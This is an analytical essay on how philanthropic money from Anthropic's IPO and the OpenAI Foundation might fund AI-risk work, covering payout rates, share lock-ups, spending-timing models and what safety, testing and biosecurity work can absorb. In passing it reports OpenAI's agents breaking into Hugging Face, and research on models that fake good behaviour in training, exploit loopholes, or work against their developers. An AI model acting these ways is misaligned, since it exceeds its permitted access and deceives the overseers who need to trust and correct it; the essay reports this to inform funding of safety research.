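Reich calls donor-advised funds (DAFs) warehouses for charitable money. In the Asterisk discussion, he said wealth advisers were encouraging Anthropic employees to take the tax benefit and leave the money in a DAF for as long as they liked, which he thinks will especially tempt young, busy donors. Average payout rates suggest less delay. Berger puts the rate for DAFs at about 20%, and Bradach puts it at about 25%, compared with 7% for private foundations.

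But the evidence on individual accounts supports Reich's warning that an average can hide idle ones. Bradach cites a 2024 study by the DAF Research Collaborative, a group of academics, which found that 22% of accounts were dormant and another 30% paid out less than 10%. Sakaue and colleagues give a median payout rate of 9%. A low median is compatible with a high average. If four accounts with $25 million each pay out nothing and one account with $100 million pays out half, together they pay out $50 million of $200 million. The average is then 25%, but the median is zero and half the money is in idle accounts.

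The usual average also overstates how much reaches working charities, because it counts transfers from one DAF to another as grants. It also divides this year's grants by last year's assets, which leaves out new contributions. By this method, an account that starts the year with $10 million, receives another $10 million and grants $5 million has a payout rate of 50%, though it granted only a quarter of its money.

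Allardice and Goldberg, like Reich, blame the providers' fees. They report that the financial company Fidelity earned more than $1 billion in five years from running its charitable arm, the largest DAF provider. Both men lead organisations that would benefit if donors emptied their accounts, but Bradach describes the same incentive. A 2021 bill in Congress would have required DAFs to distribute each contribution within 15 years, but it stalled. That limit would do little anyway for donors who think the next few years are decisive.

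Bradach thinks that without DAFs, donors would keep much of the money in their own accounts instead of giving it away. The employees' pledges and the company match make up only about 14% of the $470 billion, so even if DAFs paid out very little of that money, the total would not fall much unless the founders use DAFs too.

### Binding promises and the lock-up

A DAF does make a promise binding. "The money is gone," one very wealthy donor told Bradach. Once shares are in the account, a donor can't take them back, even if she never recommends a grant.

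The Anthropic founders' voluntary pledges have no such force, and shares that employees have promised but not yet transferred are also uncertain.

The lock-up keeps many employees from giving away most of their shares before spring 2027. It ends in stages, which Financial Express lists from the prospectus:

| Start of the release period | Most shares that could be released |
|---|---|
| First day of trading, then until early February 2027 | 1.6 billion |
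| After the annual results for 2026 | 4.1 billion over about ten weeks |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by mid-May at the latest | 3 billion at once, then 1.8 billion over about ten weeks |

Three billion shares could be released on one day in spring, about three times as many as Anthropic sold in its IPO. If many holders sell at once, the price could fall just as employees become free to give. A charity that receives shares at that time would have to sell them in the same market. Large grants from this money are therefore unlikely before the second half of 2027.

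### Will the AI donors give faster?

Sceptics expect the new donors to behave like earlier ones. Geneva Global, a philanthropy consultancy, quotes Allardice, who doubts that donors will give $50 billion a year, since the very rich usually give about 1.2% of their assets. It also quotes the journalist Michael Kavate, who could find almost no major billionaires besides MacKenzie Scott and Feeney who consistently spent at least 10% of their fortunes on philanthropy each year. Some also remember 2022, when people in effective altruism planned "megaprojects" for Sam Bankman-Fried's money a few months before it disappeared.

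At 1.2%, the $470 billion would provide $5.6 billion a year for all causes. That is probably too pessimistic, because nearly half of the AI money already belongs to a charity. The signers' foundations, whose median is 9.2%, are a better guide for that money. The sceptics' comparison is fair for the founders' shares until the founders transfer them, because those shares are still private wealth.

The main argument for expecting the money to be granted quickly is that these donors think time is short. Reich, who is otherwise critical of large donors, said that Anthropic's newly wealthy staff will give quickly if they have "the courage of their convictions". Adam Nash told the Associated Press that people who work in AI are already giving, but he has a commercial interest because he heads Daffy, which sells a donor-advised fund (DAF) service.

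Urgency can also slow giving, because people who think the next few years are decisive are likely to spend them working on AI, which leaves little time for grants. Bradach notes that the few donors who are giving away large parts of their wealth, such as the Arnolds and Bill Gates, spend most of their working time on their giving. The Anthropic founders have a company to run, so they would have to delegate decisions that most rich donors prefer to make themselves.

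Moskovitz and Tuna delegated their grantmaking, and Coefficient Giving's AI commitments are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. The OpenAI Foundation has started much more slowly. This may be partly because shares in an unlisted company are hard to sell, and the foundation could speed up after a listing.

### An estimate of yearly grants for AI risk

A simple formula combines these uncertainties:

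yearly grants for AI risk = assets × share honoured × payout rate × share going to AI risk

The asset values come from the earlier calculation of what the promises would be worth at half the IPO price, at the IPO price and at twice that price.

The share honoured is the part of those assets that donors actually make available for public purposes. It can't fall very far, because the OpenAI Foundation already has its shares. Suppose the founders and employees, with the company match, deliver only 36% of what they promised, the proportion of dead Giving Pledge signers who clearly kept their word, and the Public Benefit Fund spends nothing. About 60% of the $470 billion would still be available. If the fund spends its shares and the founders and employees deliver just under half, the figure is 80%.

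Even the low payout rate of 2% is four times the OpenAI Foundation's rate for 2026. The middle rate of 7% is Bradach's average for private foundations, and the high rate of 15% is Ransohoff's upper assumption.

#### How much goes to AI risk

Early allocations suggest that AI risk will get a minority of the money. The OpenAI Foundation expects to spend $250 million of its promised $1 billion on AI resilience in 2026, a category that includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The FTX Future Fund, whose donor and staff took AI risk seriously, put only 15% of its money into AI. About half of Coefficient's expected giving in 2026 is for AI, but Moskovitz and Tuna have funded this work for more than a decade. Coefficient also raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mainly supports global health, to $1 billion in July. It expected considerably more money for that kind of work in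 future, according to KSL.

The evidence on Anthropic's money is thinner and mixed. At least one founder plans to give to Trump Accounts, which are unrelated to AI risk. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that employees favour AI safety and effective altruism, but effective altruists also give heavily to global health and animal welfare. The $200 million that Anthropic promised for research on AI and workers counts as AI risk funding only if the risk is defined broadly.

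The overall share would be 32% if the OpenAI Foundation stayed at 25%, the founders and employees gave half of their money to AI risk, and the Public Benefit Fund gave a tenth. The high case therefore uses 30%. The low and middle cases, 10% and 20%, are guesses that allow for a narrower definition of AI risk and for donors with broader interests.

#### Three cases

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

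| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | $235 billion | $470 billion | $995 billion |
| Share honoured | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Payout rate | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Share going to AI risk | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **Yearly grants for AI risk** | **$0.3 billion** | **$5.3 billion** | **$45 billion** |

The middle case is $470 billion × 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.2, or $5.3 billion. That is about three times what all the main philanthropic funders expect to give to this work in 2026. The low case is slightly more than the OpenAI Foundation alone expects to give.

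The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the other three at their middle values.

| Factor changed | Grants at its low value | Grants at its high value |
|---|---|---|
| Payout rate | $1.5 billion | $11.3 billion |
| Assets | $2.6 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Share going to AI risk | $2.6 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Share honoured | $3.9 billion | $6.6 billion |

The payout rate has the largest effect on the total in this calculation, followed by the value of the shares. Donors can't control the share price, but they can decide how fast to pay money out. Broken promises get much of the public attention but have the smallest effect. If the founders gave nothing and everyone else gave what they promised, the total would fall by less than a quarter at the IPO price.

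The high case is much less likely than its separate parts, because the factors tend to offset each other. If share prices doubled, grantmakers could not double their grants at once, so the payout rate would fall for a time. Giving Pledge signers' wealth likewise grew faster than their giving. After a crash the rate could rise, since funders would still owe grants they had promised when they were richer. All three cases describe a year after the lock-up has ended and donors have had time to transfer their shares, so grants in 2027 will probably be well below the middle case.

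## How fast to spend

A donor with AI shares can use them to fund grants now, or hold them and make grants later with more knowledge and perhaps more money. Donors who expect transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) within ten years have good reason to spend at least 10% of their assets a year, twice the legal minimum for a private foundation. Donors who expect it around 2050 have less reason to spend quickly.

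Donors have good reasons to wait. Their assets may grow, and they will learn which safety work succeeds. Growing a field too fast also wastes money, as Carnegie found when many of his libraries had no trained librarians. But some work takes years to mature. In *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, gives the example of building up AI safety research in China. A donor who waits three years can still fund that work, but more money can't replace the three years of training lost.

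### Trammell's case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell made the most general case for waiting in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). He asked how a donor should divide a fund between grants and investment, given the interest rate, the changing cost of doing good and the behaviour of other funders. He concluded that donors who care as much about future people as about present ones should usually invest most of their money.

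He explained his reasons in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris 2020). At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $130,000 in a century and $17 million in two. Later donors will also know more. For example, nobody could have paid for malaria nets 200 years ago, when doctors did not know about germs. And this year is unlikely to be the time in history when money can do the most good.

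In a simple model, there is one donor and returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending adds the same benefit. The best plan is then to spend a fixed fraction of the fund each year, equal to the donor's discount rate. This rate is the yearly reduction in how much the donor values a future benefit, plus the yearly chance that the money becomes useless. The interest rate doesn't affect this fraction. A higher interest rate makes waiting more rewarding, but it also gives the donor more to spend later, so each later dollar adds less benefit, and the two effects cancel.

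A donor who values all generations equally and sees a 0.5% chance each year of losing the fund would spend 0.5% a year. With the same values, she would spend 10% a year if she saw a 10% chance each year that advanced AI would make the money useless.

Critics of patience point out that a fund may not survive for centuries, or that later trustees may abandon its purpose. Trammell accepts that patience is a mistake if we owe much less to future people than to present ones. *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* adds that recipients can invest too. If poor households received $10 billion today and put it in shares earning 7% a year, they would have $8.68 trillion in a century. A research group can likewise keep part of a large early grant in reserve.

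Trammell's own reasoning may favour speed on AI risk. In 2020 he thought patient donors should not spend their reserves on COVID-19, because governments and impatient donors would pay to fight it and most of the damage would be over within years. He wanted to save the money for crises with unusually long-lasting effects, and losing control of advanced AI would be one. He also advised patient donors to consider when others spend, since they can wait for early spenders to run out of money. In AI safety, most of the other donors' money will come later, so a donor with cash now can do more by spending first.

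### A model of spending on AI safety

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated how fast funders should spend to give it the best chance of going well. They treated all funders as one, with a single pot of money to divide between research and influence over AI development. The main inputs were:

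- Money: the fund starts with $4 billion. It grows by 20% a year at first and by 8.5% in the long run.
- Research: doubling a year's spending produces 23% more progress. Old research slowly loses its relevance.
- Influence: doubling a year's spending produces 15% more. Half of any influence fades within about three years, and competition makes it more expensive.
- Arrival date: the user supplies a forecast, which the model turns into a probability for each year.
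- Success: the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve. Early gains in research and influence help little, then each gain helps a lot, then extra gains matter less again.

For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives by the chance that it goes well if it arrives. It adds up the results, discounted 2% a year for other disasters, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total. The table shows the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund.

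| Median forecast for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–6.5% |

The forecast date matters most when safety is hard. With decades to go, the fund can save until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve. With eight years to go, saving would take too long, so the best plan in the model is to spend quickly. These rates depend on the time remaining, so a 2030 forecast made in 2022 is equivalent to a 2034 forecast made today. In 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the field was spending no more than 3% a year.

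There is little reason to trust the exact percentages. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". More than half of the wealth behind the $4 billion starting sum belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company went bankrupt less than three weeks after the article appeared. Trammell also found a flaw, which Cook later acknowledged, in an optional feature that lets funders spend their remaining money when AGI is clearly close, but the main results don't use this feature.

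Correcting the inputs to reflect slower growth would lower the best spending rate, while correcting them to reflect a larger starting fund would raise it, because a rich funder can immediately spend enough to reach the steep part of the curve. If a fifth of the promised AI shares went to AI risk, the fund would be more than 20 times as large as Cook and Corlouer assumed. But their model keeps the returns to spending constant over time. They thought a shortage of grantmakers and projects was holding the field back in 2022, and a fund that size would make the shortage worse.

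An earlier model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, recommended spending no more than 5% a year, even if AGI was forecast to arrive early. One likely reason for the difference is that it assigned value to money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer's model assigned none.

### Whether to save for the intelligence explosion

Forethought researchers Will MacAskill (formerly of the FTX Future Fund) and Tom Davidson argued in July 2026 that money spent later could be very valuable. They expect an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems speed up AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they proposed making most grants during that period instead of before it.

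They thought AI investments could grow 10 to 100 times by then. A donor could also pay for AI labour instead of searching for scarce staff, and find bargains while large institutions were still adapting. They also warned that a rush of money could attract grifters and that donors' values could change while they waited. MacAskill worried that the plan would fail if donors can learn to give on a large scale only through years of practice, which AI can't speed up. Both thought the case for waiting was much weaker for small donors.

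Manifund, a charity that runs a regranting programme, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. According to the reply, MacAskill had suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5% of its current budget by the end of 2029. Manifund preferred 30% to 50%. If assets do not grow, Manifund's range is roughly 10% to 18% a year and MacAskill's figure is 1.5%, which is less than a private foundation must legally spend.

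Manifund's strongest objection to waiting is that future donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor with $1 billion could supply half of a field's funding this year. If she waits until her investment has grown tenfold, she has $10 billion. But the $100 billion a year that other donors might give has also grown tenfold, to $1 trillion, so she supplies only about 1% of the total. High returns on AI shares are therefore a weak reason to wait when nearly everyone else holds the same shares. Manifund also argued that organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. It has an interest in the outcome because it suggested that donors give $100 million to its own programme.

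Cheap AI labour is still a good reason to save some money for later. But MacAskill also wants donors to fund the good opportunities that exist now, which he estimated at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Philanthropic funders already expect to spend $1.8 billion on AI risk in 2026, so the practical dispute is over how much more to spend. A reader of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* attributed the dispute to a difference in aims. MacAskill thinks possible futures vary enormously in value even if humanity survives, so he cares more than his critics do about having money to influence which one comes about.

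### Giving before the Anthropic money arrives

In December 2025 the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman argued that ordinary donors should give sooner because Anthropic's employees might soon have billions to donate. He normally gave away half his income and was considering drawing on his savings to give more.

Kaufman imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A supporter with $200,000 could give it all now, bringing the charity's budgets to $1.2 million and then $10 million, or split it evenly, bringing them to $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's. Giving it this year would also help the charity grow in time to use the later money well.

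His forecasts proved cautious. He cited a $300 billion valuation for Anthropic and a prediction market forecast of a listing around June 2027. Anthropic went public seven months earlier, at five times that valuation. Transformer reported that Sam Anschell of Coefficient Giving also urged organisations to prepare for more press attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money came.

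#### A worked example

Kaufman's argument becomes a simple calculation if returns are logarithmic. If a field spends *S* dollars a year and the benefit is ln(*S*), one extra dollar adds 1/*S*. If yearly spending on AI risk rises fivefold in three years, from $1.8 billion to $9 billion, an extra dollar spent now adds five times as much benefit as one spent three years from now.

The donor could invest the dollar in the meantime. At 9% a year it would grow to $1.30, which reduces the advantage of giving now from 5 to about 3.9. In general:

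advantage of giving now = growth in the field's spending ÷ growth in the investment

Waiting would be better only if the investment grew more than fivefold, or about 71% a year. AI shares have sometimes grown that fast, but if the new donors hold them too, that growth raises the field's future spending.

The calculation fails if the new money won't go to the causes the donor supports. Anthropic's employees are unlikely to pay for campaigns to halt AI development, so a donor to such a campaign has less reason to hurry. The calculation also fails if a field can't use more money yet, or needs to reach a certain size before it achieves much. Learning more before giving can also outweigh the benefit of giving early. A donor who could choose grants four times as good in three years would lose nothing by waiting.

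Large donors gain less from spending early because their own grants use up the best opportunities. If one donor adds $1.8 billion to a field that already spends $1.8 billion, the average benefit per dollar is about 69% of the benefit from her first dollar. She should spread the money over several years so that an extra dollar would do about as much good in each.

#### Ransohoff's 12 to 18 months

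Ransohoff wrote in May 2026 that the next 12 to 18 months, ending between May and November 2027, would matter most. Because of the lock-up, large grants from employees' shares are unlikely before the second half of 2027, when most of that period will be over.

Donors who already have cash must therefore pay for most of the early work. In the Asterisk discussion, Berger advised them to spend faster because there may be fewer cheap gaps to fill once more money arrives. The Anthropic founders are now among these donors. Their IPO share sales raised slightly more, before tax, than all philanthropic funders expect to spend on AI risk this year.

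The dates are a judgement, and no change is known to happen after 18 months. The reasoning behind them applies until the new money arrives, so if the money came later, the field would also have longer to prepare.

### The risk of holding AI shares

For most of the new donors, waiting to spend means keeping a fortune in one company. Each Anthropic founder holds shares worth more than $20 billion, and the employees together hold an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders sold only about 1.4% of their shares in the IPO. Anthropic has committed to spend $451.6 billion on computing and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO* (2026). That is about twice the money it has after the listing, so its share price depends on continued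 rapid growth.

TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warned that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside checks on AI just as the need for them grew. The need would grow if an accident or a reckless race between struggling companies caused the fall. If shares fell because AI progress had stalled, safety work would become less urgent and a smaller budget would do less harm.

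One reason to hold Anthropic shares is that they will probably rise if AI advances faster than expected, giving donors more money when safety work is most urgent. Investors call this mission hedging. The hedge is imperfect because Anthropic could lose to a competitor while AI as a whole advanced quickly, and successful governance work could also lower the share price.

The table compares three ways to handle $10 billion in AI shares over five years. The price changes once, after the first year's sale, and then stays at its new level. The figures leave out interest and tax.

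| Approach | Price halves | Price doubles | Price falls 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell everything now | $10 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Sell a fifth each year | $6 billion | $18 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Hold, then sell after the change | $5 billion | $20 billion | $2 billion |

If a $10 billion stake is equally likely to halve or double, holding it produces $12.5 billion on average. But with logarithmic returns, a donor who supplies nearly all of a field's money would value that gamble no more than a certain $10 billion, because √(5 × 20) = 10. Selling a fifth each year is worth slightly more, √(6 × 18), or about $10.4 billion.

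Now suppose safety money matters twice as much if the price doubles, because a doubling would mean AI is advancing quickly. Holding is then worth $12.6 billion and selling on a schedule $12.5 billion. The schedule is the best choice in the first case and almost the best in the second, so it suits a donor who doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

A spending schedule still leaves grantees exposed to a crash in AI shares. When funders promise a grant, they can protect the grantee from losses like those that followed FTX's collapse by selling enough shares to cover it. Small donors have another reason to sell early. If AI shares crash, most other funders' budgets will shrink, and money kept in cash or government bonds will do more good.

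The Patient Philanthropy Fund already exists for that purpose. It started in 2021 with $1 million from Jaan Tallinn and other donors and aimed to raise $100 million (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). Trammell, who helped design it, expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". AI could cause either, but a reserve invested mainly in AI shares would not help if AI caused a fall in funding.

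### Spending everything or lasting forever

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, set up a fund in 1917 that helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. He thought permanent foundations became cautious and bureaucratic, and that later generations could pay for their own needs. In 1928 he told the trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before the deadline.

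The Rosenwald Fund kept nearly all of its money in Sears shares, which lost more than 90% of their value between 1929 and 1932. The fund had to cut its programmes and ask other foundations to help with grants it had already promised. Its plan to close by a set date did not protect it, because the trustees still had to decide when to sell the shares.

A permanent foundation can respond to dangers that its founder never imagined. Carnegie's foundation was 80 years old when a study it had paid for helped to secure the Soviet arsenal. But permanence makes little sense for AI risk if the decisive years come soon. If transformative AI arrived in ten years, a fund that earns 9% a year and pays out 5% would be 42% larger than it is today, with most of its money unspent.

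Reich advises donors who use a DAF to commit to paying out 10% or 20% a year. With a 9% annual return, a fund that pays out 10% a year has 83% of its original value after ten years, while one that pays out 20% has about 25%. A donor who wants to use most of a fortune before the mid-2030s therefore needs a rate closer to 20%, or a fixed closing date. If she is unsure of her forecast, she can put a smaller part in a separate reserve with a later closing date.

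## What AI safety and governance work can absorb

Philanthropic funders expect to give $1.8 billion to work on AI risk in 2026. On the middle estimate, the new AI money would add $5.3 billion a year, for a total of about $7 billion. The field could not absorb that much by hiring alone, but it could absorb more by buying computing power for AI systems that do research and by funding defences against biological and cyber attacks, where equipment is a large part of the cost.

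### How many people $7 billion would pay

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted about 600 full-time workers in technical AI safety and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The count leaves out researchers who split their time between safety and other work. The technical group had been growing by 21% a year and the policy group by about 30%. If both kept growing at those rates, the field now has roughly 1,400 full-time workers.

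Employing one person for a year costs perhaps $250,000 to $500,000, including salary, office and management. At that price, $7 billion would pay 14,000 to 28,000 people, or 10 to 20 times the current workforce. If the field grew by 25% a year, it would take about ten years to reach even 14,000, and many of the new donors expect transformative AI before then.

At the same costs, the field's current payroll would be $350 million to $700 million a year. Funders already expect to give more than twice the higher figure in 2026, partly because some grants cover several years and others pay for equipment or for people not included in the count, such as biologists.

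### Alignment and interpretability research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability research examines a model's internals to learn how it produces its answers. Redwood Research works mainly on two alignment problems: how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm, and how to detect a model that behaves well in training just to avoid being changed. Coefficient Giving's November 2025 grant paid for this work, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

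Coefficient has since promised Redwood more than $70 million over two years. That is over $35 million a year, enough to pay 70 to 140 people if Redwood spent nothing on computing. Ten times as much would pay 700 to 1,400 people, more than the 2025 count found in the whole technical field. No single group could grow that much in a few years, so the money would have to go to many new ones.

Sampura Research, a new group founded by two former Google researchers, has raised $6.5 million and has promises of another $4.2 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*. It plans to build a "judge" that combines human and AI reviewers to stop models from exploiting loopholes, and to compare it with judges that use only AI or only people. A hundred such groups would cost about $1.1 billion and need around 200 founders who could lead a research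 programme. Funders would run out of such founders long before they ran out of money.

AI companies are one place to look for people to do AI safety work. NDTV Profit reports that more than 1,100 researchers at top AI companies have signed a petition asking the US government to help slow AI development, about as many as the whole safety field had in 2025. Signing a petition is much easier than leaving a well-paid job, but even a tenth of the signatories would be a large addition to the field.

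Universities are another place the money could go. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, with £15 million in July 2025, and money from governments, charities and companies has since raised the total to £27 million. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, and some come with computing power and expert advice. The first 60 recipients therefore got at most £450,000 each on average. Ten times the money would pay for about 600 such grants. The project accepts work in economics, game theory, cryptography and other established fields, which have far more researchers than AI safety does. But many of these researchers would be new to AI safety and would need guidance from the same few experienced people.

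### Independent testing of models

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. Even at $500,000 per person-year, those 18 person-days cost less than $40,000. The investigators' skills had taken years and millions of dollars to build, but during the investigation the scarce resource was permission to look inside the company.

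OpenAI similarly acknowledges that, in research generally, independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models (the most capable ones) and a lot of computing power. A grant can pay to use models that companies sell to the public, but it can't buy access to unreleased models or internal records unless a company agrees or a government requires it.

Funding in this area has been small. AI developers and charitable donors set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with just over $10 million, partly to pay for independent tests, and one round drew more than 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. With ten times as much money, the fund could pay 200 to 400 testers for a year. But unless testers got better access to models, many would test the same public ones, so a donor who wants better testing may do more good by funding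 work on laws that guarantee access.

### Governance research and policy work

A Washington think tank such as the Institute for Progress costs about $10 million a year by Ransohoff's figures, enough for 20 to 40 people. At that rate, $100 million a year would fund ten of them.

Many people want to do such work. In August 2026 OpenAI chose 14 policy projects from more than 400 applications, according to Scientific American. One will create an international system for sharing information about biological threats from AI. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that the 14 will share $1 million, or about $70,000 each. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 140 projects, about a third of the applications. The money is the company's own and is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

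Policy work also needs politicians who are willing to listen, and finding them became much easier after the Hugging Face breach. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, went to Washington to see one member of Congress, and about six came in with questions. thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* relays this account and a national poll in which nearly 80% of Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development. But voters ranked AI 22nd among 39 issues, so a politician who ignores it loses little.

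Opponents of strict rules also have money. Leading the Future, a political group opposed to rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", has been spending millions of dollars on at least 48 congressional races, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million. But Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026) reported that the group received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while political groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of campaign money.

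Congress has limited time for AI. A tenth think tank commenting on the same bill will add much less than the first did. Extra money would probably achieve more in state governments and other countries, or on detailed work that officials will need later, such as methods for auditing an AI company.

### Training new researchers

Charities and companies run training programmes that usually give people a stipend, a mentor and computing power for several months of research. Anthropic's fellows programme, for example, supports independent researchers who mostly publish their results, according to THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026).

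Between 2,000 and 2,500 people will probably finish such fellowships in 2026, more than the field employed in 2025. Many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and many leave places empty because too few people meet their standards.

Anthropic's national fellowship gives a rough idea of what fellowships cost. TNW reports that the company will spend $150 million to place 1,000 fellows in non-profits of all kinds, or $150,000 each. At that price, this year's AI safety fellowships would cost $300 million to $375 million, and ten times as many would cost over $3 billion. The field would run out of experienced people to supervise the fellows, and then of jobs to offer them, before it ran out of applicants.

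Donors can reduce this problem by training people who are already senior in other fields. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two recent examples: a paid placement of six weeks to six months at Anthropic for established technical leaders, and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Someone who has run a laboratory or a security team could supervise others much sooner than a new graduate.

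### Defences against biological and cyber attacks

Advanced AI could help someone design a dangerous virus or break into a power grid. Making society harder to attack can reduce the harm regardless of who built the AI or what safeguards it has.

SecureBio, a non-profit, looks for new diseases by sequencing all the genetic material in samples of waste water and nasal swabs, then searching the results for anything suspicious. Ordinary tests find only the germs they are designed for, so they could miss an engineered virus. SecureBio's process now takes 14 days from sample to result. A $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation is meant to cut that to three days within a year, mostly through faster transport, automation and better data processing. The grant will also extend the swab programme to three more cities.

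SecureBio's laboratory can handle more than 80 samples a week, but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive. It is short of money, which is unusual in work on AI risk. SecureBio thinks a system able to protect a whole country would need far more than this grant, so it could probably use ten times as much, or $172 million, once the faster method works. Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists two much smaller earlier grants to the group, of $3.4 million and $4 million.

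Beyond some point, more sequencing would help only if health officials could act on a warning. To act, they would need stocks of protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and vaccines that manufacturers can produce quickly. These could absorb billions of dollars, and factories and suppliers already exist for many of them.

Cyber defence is harder to expand. Large companies can protect themselves, but a small water utility may have no one on staff who can install a fix, even if the software that found the problem was free. The first shortage would probably be of skilled technicians.

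### Computing power for research done by AI

AI systems now write code, run experiments and analyse results, so a donor can buy research without hiring more people. The table shows how many people could be employed for $7 billion a year if each also had a computing budget, including the use of AI models.

| Computing budget per person | People paid at $250,000 each | People paid at $500,000 each |
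|---|---|---|
| None | 28,000 | 14,000 |
| $500,000 | 9,300 | 7,000 |
| $2 million | 3,100 | 2,800 |
| $5 million | 1,330 | 1,270 |

Today's 1,400 people could spend the whole $7 billion if each spent about $5 million a year. In practice, their budgets would vary widely, because a policy analyst needs little computing power. If only technical researchers spent the money, each would have to spend about $9 million a year.

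The supply of computing would probably not be the limit. Anthropic's commitments for computing and infrastructure through 2030 average about $110 billion a year, so $7 billion is about 6% of one company's annual commitments.

How much good research the money would produce depends on how much of the work still needs a person. Suppose AI does 80% of each project and people do the other 20%, such as choosing the question and checking the answer. Each person can then finish at most five times as many projects, however much computing power they have. AI would have to do 90% of the work for 1,400 people to match the output of 14,000, and 95% for them to match 28,000. Some technical work may already be close to that level of automation, especially experiments that a program can score automatically, but persuading a government to adopt a rule is not.

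Checking results is particularly important in safety research, because the AI systems doing the work may have the faults the research is meant to find. A large computing budget therefore makes experienced researchers more valuable, since they have to decide which results to trust. Much of the money would also go back to AI companies as payment for their models.

A donor could start by offering current grantees much larger computing budgets and seeing which produce better work. This needs no new organisations, and if the results are poor, the donor can stop within months, which is much easier than laying off a thousand new staff.

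### The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme

The largest new donor to work on AI risk has chosen a broad definition of it. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme, which covers four areas:

- Biological threats: preventing, detecting and treating engineered diseases.
- Cybersecurity: protecting important organisations that can't afford strong defences.
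- Model safety: alignment research, independent testing and public systems for checking models in use.
- Young people: research on how AI affects children's learning, relationships and development.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba explains the choice by comparing AI with electricity. Early wiring started fires and killed people. Electricity became safe through insulation, circuit breakers, building codes and independent testing laboratories, which no single company could have provided. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that the foundation now sees alignment as one part of the problem.

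Zaremba partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison when he says that AI is moving much faster. Electrical safety improved over decades, through accidents that society could survive. Defences built the same way would come too late if the first serious accident with AI were a catastrophe.

The foundation had little experience with such work. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, including $1 million to a fund for AI safety and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for alignment research (Observer, 2026). In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, nearly all of it through a programme for community groups (Slashdot, *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion*, 2026).

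The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme grew quickly in 2026, and by the middle of the year it was completing more than $130 million in grants. The best documented of its grants is the one to SecureBio. The foundation has also announced $100 million for research on Alzheimer's and other diseases, $250 million for studying AI's effects on jobs, and more than $125 million for health data. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the health data funding as a first round. Across all programmes, the foundation approved $1 billion in eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

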